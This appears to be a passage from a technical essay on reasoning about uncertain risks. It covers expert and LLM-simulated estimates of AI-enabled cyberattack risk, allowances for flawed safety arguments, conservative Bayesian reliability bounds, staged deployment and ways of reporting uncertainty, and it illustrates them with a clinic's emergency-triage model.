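The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, using incident reports and other records. They then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity tests. Linking test results to real attacks in this way relies almost entirely on judgement. Nine human experts made these estimates for one of the nine risk models, on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, and the process can take weeks or months. For the other eight risk models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert reviewed the results.

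The ransomware model allows a direct comparison between the human and simulated experts. On average, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if all three quantities in the formula were 70% too low, the expected damage would be 97% too low. With the human experts' estimates, the completed model sometimes showed an increase in risk due to AI more than ten times larger than with the simulated experts' estimates.

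The human experts' uncertainty was also very wide and lopsided. More than three-quarters of the simulated results fell below their average total risk, because a few runs with enormous damage pulled the average up. Their distributions became more extreme as they considered more capable AI, which makes sense because they had not yet seen such systems in use. The language model's uncertainty showed no clear pattern. Its simulated experts agreed more than the humans did, but this may only mean that five roles played by one model are less diverse than nine people.

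Both groups made mistakes. One human expert gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had ignored that figure. The language model sometimes estimated a lower risk from a more capable system, even though it had been told that the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could.

Seven of the nine models showed a higher risk with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. The other two showed a lower risk, partly because the language model estimated that the tools of the time would hinder attackers. It also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI, which excluded the rare, very costly outcomes that had raised the original average. Part of the apparent reduction therefore came from how the language model expressed its uncertainty, but an analyst who looked only at the final figures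 might have attributed all of it to AI making these attacks less dangerous.

The models also leave out how defenders would respond and how well AI companies' safeguards would keep attackers from using the systems. They treat the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions and suggest that comparisons between risks are more useful.

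### False precision

A critic might ask why anyone should produce estimates that even the people making them don't want used. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) supports quantifying AI risks but warns that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise-looking ones. A manager who reads that the expected damage is $4.3 million may forget that the figure came from nine people's guesses.

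Consulting more experts doesn't solve the problem. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 broad risks. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% probability that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average answer. Surveying ten times as many experts would make it much narrower, even if none of them had new evidence about AI. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

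Defenders of such estimates reply that people still make a judgement when they leave out the number. Suppose the clinic's managers would withdraw the model if they expected more than one severe harm a year. At a miss rate of 0.001, they expect ten missed emergencies a year. If they keep using the model, they are acting as if at most one missed emergency in ten leads to severe harm, even if nobody has written that down. Writing it down lets a doctor who thinks the true figure is three in ten object. It also makes the estimate easier to check later, since a prediction that damage will rise tenfold is much easier to prove wrong than a prediction that it will rise "significantly".

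This is a good reason to state estimates explicitly, but not to make them look exact. To decide whether to keep the model, the managers only need to know whether the chance of severe harm after a miss is above or below 0.1. The plausible range is 0.02 to 0.3, so the doctors' judgement doesn't settle the question, and reporting only 0.09 would hide that.

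## Allowing for mistakes in the safety argument

The clinic's bound of 0.001 holds only if the assumptions about independence, labels and the mix of patients are right. The clinic can correct for a mistake that someone has noticed, such as a test with too few children, but there may be others that nobody has noticed, and they affect the likelihood of harm too.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, account for such mistakes by dividing the probability of a harm into two parts. If *X* is the harm and *A* means that the safety argument is sound, then

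$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A safety report gives only *P*(*X* | *A*), the probability of harm (*X*) if its argument is sound (*A*). Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

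An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. At the clinic, the theory is the mathematics of random sampling, which is very unlikely to be wrong. The model includes the assumptions about independence and labels, and is the weakest part. Experts can get a model wrong even when the theory is well understood. In 1954, US scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had neglected the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients.

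Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply the same reasoning to systems such as new aircraft. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is at most one in a billion per flight, and certain that it is no worse than one in a thousand. The probability of a catastrophe on the next flight is then at most

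$$0.99 \times 10^{-9} + 0.01 \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-5}$$

This is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Improving the claim to one in a trillion would leave the bound almost unchanged, while raising the assessor's confidence from 99% to 99.9% would lower the bound to about one in a million. Checking the argument for a new system can therefore be more valuable than strengthening its conclusion.

The clinic's managers might see a 5% chance that some mistake has made the 0.001 bound wrong, and feel sure that the miss rate is at most 0.05 even then. A rate of 0.05 would mean about ten missed emergencies a week, which the nurses would notice. The bound on the expected miss rate becomes

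$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0035$$

At 10,000 emergencies a year, this is about 35 misses and 3.5 cases of severe harm. The 5% here is separate from the 5% in the 95% confidence bound, which accounts only for the chance of a lucky test result when all the assumptions hold.

A longer test of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because the second term alone is 0.0025. The managers would do better to find out how bad a mistake could be. Suppose a smaller test with different doctors and patients convinced them that the miss rate was at most 0.01 in four-fifths of the cases where the main argument fails. The bound would fall to 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.04 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.0019. Bishop and colleagues recommend such fallback claims, which bound the error rate if the main claim is wrong.

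### The least favourable prior

The worst alternative of 0.05 was itself a judgement. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) develops a method, conservative Bayesian inference, that can work without that judgement. The method has three steps.

The assessor first states only beliefs he or she can defend. The simplest kind is "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005." In general, the assessor has confidence *c* that the failure probability is at most *q*.

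Many prior distributions fit this statement. One might spread the 90% evenly between 0 and 0.0005, and another might put it all at 0.0001. In either case, the remaining 10% can lie anywhere above 0.0005. The second step is to consider all of these priors instead of choosing a convenient one, such as the uniform prior that led to the beta distribution earlier.

The third step is to find the prior that gives the worst answer to the assessor's question. If the question is how likely the system is to fail on the next demand, and nobody has used it yet, the worst prior puts probability *c* on a failure rate of *q* and probability 1 − *c* on a failure rate of 1, which is certain failure. The probability that the system fails on the next demand is then *cq* + (1 − *c*), or about 0.10 in this example.

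This result is very pessimistic. During the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, experts could not agree that the software in its main protection system failed at most once in 10,000 demands, and regulators eventually accepted a claim of one in 1,000. At one stage, people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident in the stricter figure, they could treat the weaker one as certain. Bishop and colleagues show that, with no other evidence, this reasoning requires 99.91% confidence in the stricter figure. Later tests supported the one in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

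### What failure-free operation adds

The bound improves quickly once the system starts working without failures. As in the earlier Bayesian calculation, *n* demands without a failure multiply the prior probability of each failure rate *p* by (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system certain to fail would have failed at once, so the worst prior can no longer put the remaining probability at 1. Bishop and colleagues prove that it still needs only two values, *q* and some higher value *z*. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

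$$\frac{c\,q(1-q)^n + (1-c)\,z(1-z)^n}{c\,(1-q)^n + (1-c)(1-z)^n}$$

The search is now for the value of *z* that makes this largest. A computer can find it exactly, but a good approximation takes only a few lines. Subtract *q* from the expression, then drop the second term of the denominator, which can only make the result larger. The amount by which the failure probability exceeds *q* is then at most

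$$\frac{1-c}{c}\,(z-q)\left(\frac{1-z}{1-q}\right)^n \le \frac{1-c}{c}\,(z-q)\,e^{-n(z-q)}$$

The right-hand side is largest when *z* − *q* = 1/*n*, where (*z* − *q*)*e*^(−*n*(*z* − *q*)) equals 1/(*en*). This gives the bound

$$q + \frac{1-c}{c\,e\,n}$$

where *e* is about 2.718. The most worrying alternative is therefore a failure rate about 1/*n* above the claim. A system with a much higher rate would probably have failed already, and one with a much lower rate would add little risk.

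The approximation never falls below the exact answer, and it is close to the values that Bishop and colleagues calculated for a claim of 0.0005:

| Demands without failure | Exact, 90% confidence | Approximate, 90% confidence | Exact, 99% confidence | Approximate, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00424 | 0.00459 | 0.00085 | 0.00087 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00091 | 0.00054 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 | 0.00050 |

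The formula also agrees with an example from the 2024 paper, in which an assessor has 80% confidence in a failure probability of at most one in 100,000. Bishop and colleagues say it takes about 1,000 demands without an accident to justify a bound of one in 10,000. For 1,000 demands, the formula gives 0.00001 + 0.25/(2.718 × 1,000), or 0.000102.

If the clinic started with 90% confidence in a miss rate of 0.0005, it would need only 82 emergencies without a miss to bring its expected miss rate below the limit of 0.001. The earlier test needed 2,995, but it had to support the limit with 95% confidence and no prior belief. The smaller number depends mostly on the clinic's initial 90% confidence, which it has to justify with evidence other than those 82 emergencies.

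The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every failure and that past demands are representative of future ones. Its bound never falls below *q*, however long the system runs without failing, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in a lower rate. An assessor who wants a lower bound must justify another belief, such as a small chance that the system has no faults.

### What "conservative" covers

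The least favourable prior depends on the question. In the work on self-driving cars described earlier, Zhao and colleagues asked how many miles without a death would give 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The classical method requires 275 million, so the conservative method can require either more evidence or less.

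Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much a conclusion can depend on the unstated details of a prior. They wanted about 99% confidence that a system would handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, this required 4,602 demands without a failure. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, and searched for the worst prior that matched them. An assessor who believed only those three probabilities would need 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many.

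Salako and Muhammad describe the method's conservatism as "relative, not absolute". Its answer is the worst case only for a particular question, set of beliefs and statistical model. If the model treats demands as independent when they are related, the true risk can be higher than the calculated worst case.

### Staged deployment

Developers often start a new system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. Under the formula, this can work because a short first stage limits the harm while the bound is still high. If that stage has no failures, the bound falls and the next stage can be longer.

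The clinic could begin with 500 emergencies. Its starting bound of 0.0035 allows for about 1.7 misses and 0.17 cases of severe harm. If the model misses none of the 500, the bound becomes 0.001 + 0.0194/500, or about 0.00104. But a model with a miss rate of exactly 0.001 has a 39% chance of missing at least one. Nurses should keep reading every message promptly during this stage so that the clinic finds out about any misses. That would also protect the first patients, who would otherwise bear most of the risk that comes from not knowing the model's miss rate.

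In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how much longer a system can run before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit. They call this the "confidence horizon". In their simplest version, the assessor states only the probability that the system has no dangerous faults. If that probability is 92%, any amount of operation without an accident justifies 95% confidence that five times as much further operation will also be free of accidents.

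A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, one year without an accident gives 95% confidence for about another 1.45 years instead of five. In another example, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then starts adding ten a month. The future period it can be confident about drops to about 10 months. If the company adds only three a month for the first year of production, that period never falls below about 15 months.

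Such a high probability of having no faults is plausible for a simple vehicle in a mine, but not for a car sold to the public. Over a short trial, though, a very low failure rate is almost as good as having no faults. If a developer is 80% confident that its cars will have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and it wants a 90% chance of no accidents, it can plan for three times as much operation as it has completed. It could run one test car for a month, three cars for a second month and nine for a third. The cars would then have completed 13 car-months, enough to justify another 39, or just over four months with nine cars.

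This reasoning holds only if the system and the way it is used stay the same, or at least get no worse. If the company retrains the clinic's model, or sells it to a clinic with older patients, the model's clean record may no longer apply. The record would still be useful evidence, but relying on it fully could be dangerous.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, suggest a compromise. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven through a winter without failing and now faces summer conditions. The assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Using the least favourable prior that fits these beliefs, they find that after 200 summer driving scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the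 summer rate is at most one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to 89.9%, about as much as adding 120 summer ones would. More winter driving would help little, because it can't remove the assessor's doubt about how the seasons compare.

### Logs that don't record the type of error

In the simplest version of the confidence horizon, a single accident destroys all confidence in the system. Assessors who have stated more detailed beliefs can recover some confidence after a failure, but how much depends on the records.

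*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a component that decides whether a self-driving car should carry on or intervene. The component can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, and some logs record that it failed but not in which of these ways. The paper assumes that the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the total error rate is below about one in 10 billion, and needs 95% confidence in a limit on that rate.

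Leaving the type of failure out of the log makes no difference if there are no failures. Suppose, though, that the component makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who knows the type of failure, and believes that neither type can be rarer than one in 10^15, needs about 10^13 further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. If the log omits the type, the assessor will calculate that only about a thousandth as many are needed. If the assessor knows the type but has set a minimum only for the total error rate, no number of further correct decisions will restore that confidence.

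Less information leads to a more favourable answer, even though both assessors use the least favourable prior. To see why, suppose the clinic's model is either good, with 90% probability, or bad. A good model makes one error per 10,000 messages, but nearly all of these are false alarms, and it misses an emergency only once in 10 million messages. A bad model makes one error per 1,000 messages, and half of its errors are misses. The clinic's model makes one error in its first 1,000 messages.

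| What the log records | Probability that the model is good |
|---|---|
| One error of unknown type | 69% |
| One false alarm | 82% |
| One missed emergency | 0.4% |

The good model is extremely unlikely to miss an emergency, so a miss is strong evidence that the model is the bad one. A log that records only "an error" doesn't show which type of error occurred. The 69% is a correct average over the two types, but a cautious assessor can't rely on it, because the error may have been a miss.

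The remedy is to calculate the confidence for every combination of error types that fits the log and use the lowest. In this example the clinic would use 0.4%, unless someone looked up the message and found that the error was a false alarm. After two errors of unknown type, it would have to consider two misses, two false alarms, and one of each. Recording each error's type when it happens takes much less work than collecting thousands of times as much evidence later.

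### Objections to estimating the chance of a flaw

The clinic's managers guessed, without data, that the argument had a 5% chance of being flawed. A guess of 1% would have lowered the bound from 0.0035 to about 0.0015. Either guess is easier to defend than leaving the term out, which amounts to setting that chance to zero.

Ord and colleagues look at how often experts make mistakes. One study of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. In hospitals, where people have strong reasons to be careful, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. These figures come from other kinds of work, but they make it hard to believe that a long safety argument has only a one in a million chance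 of being wrong.

Before physicists started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a US particle accelerator, a report put the risk of its destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The accelerator had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw. The report had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have survived to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater.

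The probability of harm if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit they have little idea what it is for particle accelerators. Instead, they use the formula in reverse to find what someone would have to believe to accept the risk. The clinic can do the same. If a longer test had given a bound of 0.0005, and the chance of a mistake were still 5%, the clinic would meet its limit only if a mistake would leave the miss rate at about 0.01 or lower. The managers can then look for evidence on whether the rate would be that low.

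Allowing for mistakes in a safety argument is more likely to raise a very low risk estimate than to lower it. When a report puts a probability at one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. For a moderate estimate, such as a 40% chance of rain, it is reasonable to object that uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it.

Ord and colleagues argue that we can still act even though no argument is ever certain. For example, nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel out. They also point out that an extra one in a million chance of disaster matters if a billion people might die, but not if one house might burn down. The clinic likewise has to compare the model with the alternative. Without the model, emergencies would wait until a nurse reached them in the ordinary queue, and some of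 those patients would also come to harm.

A second argument can reduce the remaining doubt if it is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the first. If the clinic had two independent arguments for its bound of 0.001, each with a 5% chance of being flawed, there would be a 0.25% chance that both were flawed, and the bound on the expected miss rate would be about 0.0011. If the same doctors had labelled the messages for both arguments, the second might be flawed in half of the cases where the first was, and the bound on the expected miss rate would be about 0.0022.

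Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in 10 million.

A record of past safety claims would replace some of this guesswork. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often such claims have been wrong, and how badly. The frequency of errors would help to estimate the chance that a new claim is wrong, and their size would help to estimate the failure rate if it is. Some errors have been enormous. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control software was certain to destroy the rocket, and early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

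A useful record for the clinic would list, for models that sort patients' messages, the miss rate each developer claimed and the rate clinics later found. If 10 of 200 claims had been too low, and the worst of those models missed 4% of emergencies, the managers' figures of 5% and 0.05 would look reasonable. The record would be reliable only if clinics had checked the ordinary queue for missed emergencies, because unchecked claims would otherwise count as correct.

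## Stating a likelihood that is not known exactly

The people who calculate the clinic's miss rate will probably not be the ones who decide whether to use the model. The managers will read a sentence or two in a report, and their decision may depend on the wording. Flage, Aven and colleagues argue in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* that a single probability can be enough for a person who estimates it and then acts on it. That person knows how reliable the estimate is, but a manager who receives it from someone else doesn't.

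The test of 3,000 emergencies without a miss could lead to any of these statements about the miss rate.

| Form of statement | For the clinic | What someone must supply besides the test |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | 0.00033 | A prior |
| Bound with its confidence | At most 0.0010, at 95% confidence | A confidence level |
| Second-order distribution | Median 0.00023, with a 5% chance of more than 0.0010 | A prior |
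| Imprecise probability | Mean between 0 and 0.00067 | A set of priors |
| Probability box | 80% to 100% chance of at most 0.001 | A set of priors |
| Belief function | Belief of 0.95 and plausibility of 1 that it is at most 0.001 | A weight for the evidence |
| Subjective logic | Belief of 0.9993 that the model flags an emergency, uncertainty of 0.0007 | A weight for prior ignorance |
| Number with a rating | 0.00033, moderate knowledge | A prior and a judgement of the evidence |

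All of them also assume that the test emergencies were independent and resemble the clinic's own.

### One number or one bound

A single number is the easiest form to use. The clinic can multiply it by 10,000 emergencies to get about 3.3 expected misses a year, and a company can add up these figures for all its clinics. But the number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A model that missed 332 of a million test emergencies would have the same mean miss rate of 0.00033.

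A bound reflects the amount of evidence and doesn't need a prior, but it doesn't show where below the bound the rate is likely to be. A model with 20 misses in 29,100 emergencies has the same 95% bound as the clinic's model, 0.0010, but its mean miss rate is about 0.0007, more than twice that of the clinic's model. A manager who is given only the bound may also mistake it for a forecast and plan for ten misses a year.

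### The probability of a frequency

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed giving the whole distribution for an uncertain likelihood. They thought both sides were right in the old argument over whether probability is a long-run share or a degree of belief, so they called the share "frequency" and kept "probability" for the degree of belief. To give degrees of belief a common scale, they used a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning is as confident that it will win as that they would draw a coupon numbered 632 or less.

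We can state the probability of heads on a single coin toss as a number, but to predict the share of heads in 10,000 tosses we need a curve that gives a probability to each possible share. Kaplan and Garrick call this "probability of frequency". The curve contains more information because its average is the probability of heads on the next toss, and we can't work out the curve from that average alone. For the clinic, the curve is the posterior distribution from its test, and the average is the miss rate of 0.00033.

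Kaplan and Garrick treated the size of the harm in the same way. A risk curve shows how often harm of at least a given size occurs. Analysts who presented one were always asked how confident they were in it, so Kaplan and Garrick replaced the single curve with a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. The table applies this method to the clinic, with the chance of severe harm after a miss taken as exactly 0.1.

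| Share of years with at least | Miss rate at 5th percentile | At median | At 95th percentile | Average over all rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One severe harm | 1.7% | 21% | 63% | 25% |
| Three severe harms | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 8% | 1.6% |

An ordinary risk report would show a manager only the last column. The other columns show that the 25% is an average over very different possibilities, and that a better test could raise or lower it substantially.

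After a test with no misses, it is hard to accept Kaplan and Garrick's claim that any two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same family of curves. The Jeffreys prior is as defensible as the uniform prior, and using it instead halves the clinic's mean. A smooth curve can therefore look like a result of the test even though much of its shape comes from the prior.

It can also look complete when it isn't. A critic of a reactor study had objected that no list of accidents includes the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability, using the fact that no such accident had happened yet. For the clinic, that would mean including the managers' 5% chance that the safety argument is flawed, which the table above leaves out.

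### One emergency and ten thousand

The chance that the system misses a single emergency is the mean of the posterior distribution of *p*, which is 1 in 3,002. The chance would be the same if the clinic knew that the rate was exactly 1 in 3,002.

For a year's emergencies the spread does matter. At a given miss rate *p*, the model gets through *m* emergencies without a miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. Averaging this over the posterior distribution gives

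$$\int_0^1 3001\,(1-p)^{3000}(1-p)^m\,dp = \frac{3001}{3001+m}$$

The chance of no misses in 10,000 emergencies is 23%, so the chance of at least one is 77%. An analyst who treats the mean miss rate as the known rate would calculate 1 − (1 − 1/3002)^10,000, or 96%.

| Emergencies | Chance of at least one miss, rate uncertain | The same, mean treated as known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033% | 0.033% |
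| 100 | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 77% | 96% |

As in the earlier comparison of two clinics, uncertainty about the rate also makes a very bad year more likely. Averaging the binomial probabilities in the same way gives the chance of *k* or more misses:

$$P(K \ge k) = \prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{m-i}{m+3001-i} \approx \left(\frac{m}{m+3001}\right)^k$$

For the clinic, the fraction in brackets is about 0.77, so each additional miss multiplies the probability by that amount. The clinic's limit corresponds to ten misses a year, and the chance of 11 or more is about 5.6%. An analyst who treated the mean as known would calculate 0.07%, understating the chance by a factor of about 80.

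The misses cluster because all 10,000 emergencies share the same unknown rate. If the model misses an emergency in the first week, the rate is probably higher than the clinic thought, and the clinic's estimate roughly doubles, from 1/3,002 to about 2/3,000. If the rate were known, an early miss would be no reason to expect more. The variance of the yearly number of misses is about 14.4, of which 3.3 comes from chance and 11.1 from not knowing the rate.

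A company that sells the model to 100 clinics can't rely on good and bad clinics to balance out, because they all use the same model. Out of a million emergencies, it expects 333 misses. If the miss rate were known to be exactly 333 in a million, the total would nearly always be within 40 of 333. Because the rate is uncertain, there is a 5% chance of more than 1,000 misses.

Analysts usually do such calculations by simulation, which can easily leave out the clustering. The program should draw one miss rate for the year and apply it to every emergency. If it draws a new rate for each emergency, the uncertainty averages out and the result is 96% again.

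### Ranges instead of numbers

The distribution needs a prior, and after a clean test the prior has a large influence. One response is to use many priors at once and report the range of answers. In a model developed by the statistician Peter Walley, the priors are all the beta distributions with the same total weight *s* and any mean *t* between 0 and 1. After *k* misses in *n* emergencies, the mean miss rate for one of these priors is

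$$\frac{k+st}{n+s}$$

With *s* = 2, the clinic's mean lies between 0 and 2/3,002, or 0.00067. The uniform prior is the member of the set with *t* = 0.5, so it gives the midpoint of that range. Before any test, the range runs from 0 to 1, which expresses ignorance better than the uniform prior's average of 0.5. The weight *s* works like a number of imaginary test results. Someone still has to choose it, and with *s* = 1 the upper end would be about half as high.

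The figure 0.00067 is a limit on the mean of the miss rate, though a manager could easily take it as a limit on the miss rate itself. Under the most pessimistic prior in the set, there is a 20% chance that the miss rate is above 0.001. The range is also much wider for a whole year. The chance of at least one miss lies anywhere between 0 and 95%, and the chance of 11 or more between 0 and 20%. These ranges follow correctly from such weak beliefs, but they give the managers little help.

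The usual argument for ranges is that exact numbers feel arbitrary when knowledge is poor. Flage and colleagues give the example of an analyst who must divide probability among five possible values of a quantity and can't say why one of them should get 0.2 instead of 0.3. They also note that experts who can't agree on a probability may find it no easier to agree on its lower and upper limits. Ranges work best where the experts agree on how the answer depends on some input and disagree only about the input's value. The clinic's doctors might all accept the formula for expected harms and the mean miss rate, but give different estimates, from 0.02 to 0.3, for the chance of severe harm after a miss. Without changing their estimates, they can then agree that the expected number of severe harms is between 0.07 and 1.0 a year.

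A probability box extends the range to the whole distribution, with two curves that bound the true cumulative distribution. An analyst can use it to combine a full distribution for one quantity with only an interval for another. For example, the clinic could combine the posterior distribution for the miss rate with the interval from 0.02 to 0.3 for the doctors' figure.

| Average severe harms per year | Lowest chance that the true average is at or below this | Highest chance |
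|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 99% |
| 1 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 95% | almost 100% |

The box shows which conclusions hold despite the doctors' disagreement. Every doctor's answers make an average above three a year unlikely, but the table doesn't show whether the average is below one. The doctors' answers don't support treating a line through the middle of the box as the best estimate.

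### Belief that is not committed either way

Ordinary probability has to be divided completely between a statement and its opposite. If the managers are 95% sure that the miss rate is at most 0.001, they must give 5% to a higher rate, even if they have no evidence for one. Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, remove this requirement by letting an assessor give weight to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them.

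For example, the assessor might give a weight of 0.95 to the range of miss rates from 0 to 0.001, because the test supports it, and the remaining 0.05 to the whole range from 0 to 0.05, in case the test was flawed. The "belief" in a statement is the total weight that supports it, and its "plausibility" is the total weight that doesn't contradict it. The statement that the miss rate is at most 0.001 has a belief of 0.95 and a plausibility of 1. The statement that the rate is higher has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.05. The expected miss rate can be as high as 0.0035, the figure that the managers reached earlier by allowing for a mistaken argument.

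Reporting both belief and plausibility separates a lack of evidence from evidence of danger. A reader may see a belief of 0 in a high miss rate and conclude that a high miss rate is impossible, so anyone who quotes the belief should quote the plausibility next to it.

Subjective logic, the notation that Herd and colleagues used for separate driving conditions, is related to belief functions. Its belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, calculate them from *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations:

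$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

*W* is usually 2. For the clinic, belief that the model flags an emergency is 3,000/3,002, disbelief is 0, and uncertainty is 2/3,002, or 0.00067. The miss rate is 0 if none of the uncertainty is counted as misses and 0.00067 if all of it is, so in this case the notation expresses the same range as Walley's model. Splitting the uncertainty equally between belief and disbelief gives the Bayesian mean of 0.00033.

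The notation has rules for combining opinions, which makes it convenient for long safety arguments. Herd and Heinemann used it for a component that detects traffic cones. The component found 2,334 cones in a test and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then added uncertainty by hand, since these counts do not measure the quality of the test data. During simulated driving, their method raises the belief gradually while the component performs well and lowers it at once when the component misses too many cones. They chose this rule because it reacts quickly, and they acknowledge that it departs from Bayesian updating.

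The 0.956 is roughly the share of cones that the component finds, but a reader could mistake it for the belief that the component is good enough. If the requirement were to find 99% of cones, the test would be strong evidence that the component fails it, yet the belief calculated from the counts would still be 0.956.

None of these alternatives is widely used in risk assessment. Flage and colleagues report that many analysts are sceptical of them, and that a main objection is that they lack a clear practical meaning. A probability of 0.3 can be explained as a fair price for a bet or as the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 30% of the balls are red. Walley's ranges can also be explained in terms of betting, as running from the highest price at which someone would buy a bet to the lowest at which they would sell it. It is harder to explain to a manager what a weight of 0.05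 on a set of miss rates means in practice.

### Rating the knowledge behind a number

Flage and colleagues recommend giving decision makers both the probability and the knowledge behind it. Two assessments can give the same probability even if one is based on plenty of relevant data and agreement among experts, and the other on hardly any data and strong assumptions. An analyst can show the difference by rating the knowledge as strong, medium or poor.

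The clinic's miss rate might be rated medium, because 3,000 test results support it but nobody has checked whether the doctors overlooked emergencies. The 0.1 chance of severe harm would be rated poor. The expected number of harms depends on both figures, so its rating can hardly be better than poor.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. According to *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Zanetti, 2023), the panel's reports use "very likely" for a probability of 90% to 100%, and rate confidence in a finding from very low to very high. The panel's guidance says that readers should not interpret the confidence scale as a probability.

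Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, suggest using such ratings in AI evaluation. They reviewed studies of bias in hiring tools and found that only one of 21 common measures could express uncertainty as a probability. Three-quarters of the time, the studies reported results with no estimate of variability. Wilson and colleagues stress that a rating describes the available knowledge, not the assessor's skill. A careful assessment with little data gets a weak rating, even though it may be better work than a careless one with a lot of data.

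A rating is easy to understand, and it can cover doubts that nobody knows how to quantify. But it doesn't show how far off the number may be, or in which direction, so an enthusiastic manager can read "0.33 severe harms a year, poor knowledge" as permission to ignore the harms, while a nervous one can read it as a warning that there may be many more. People also can't put the rating into a formula, so they tend to leave it out when they copy the number into another report.

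### Carrying the uncertainty through to harm

The clinic's central estimate is 10,000 × 0.00033 × 0.1, or 0.33 severe harms a year. Taking the upper end of both uncertain quantities gives 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.3, or 3 a year. Although 0.001 is the 95% bound on the miss rate, 3 is not generally a 95% bound on the yearly harms, and this would be true even if the doctors' upper figure of 0.3 were also a 95% bound.

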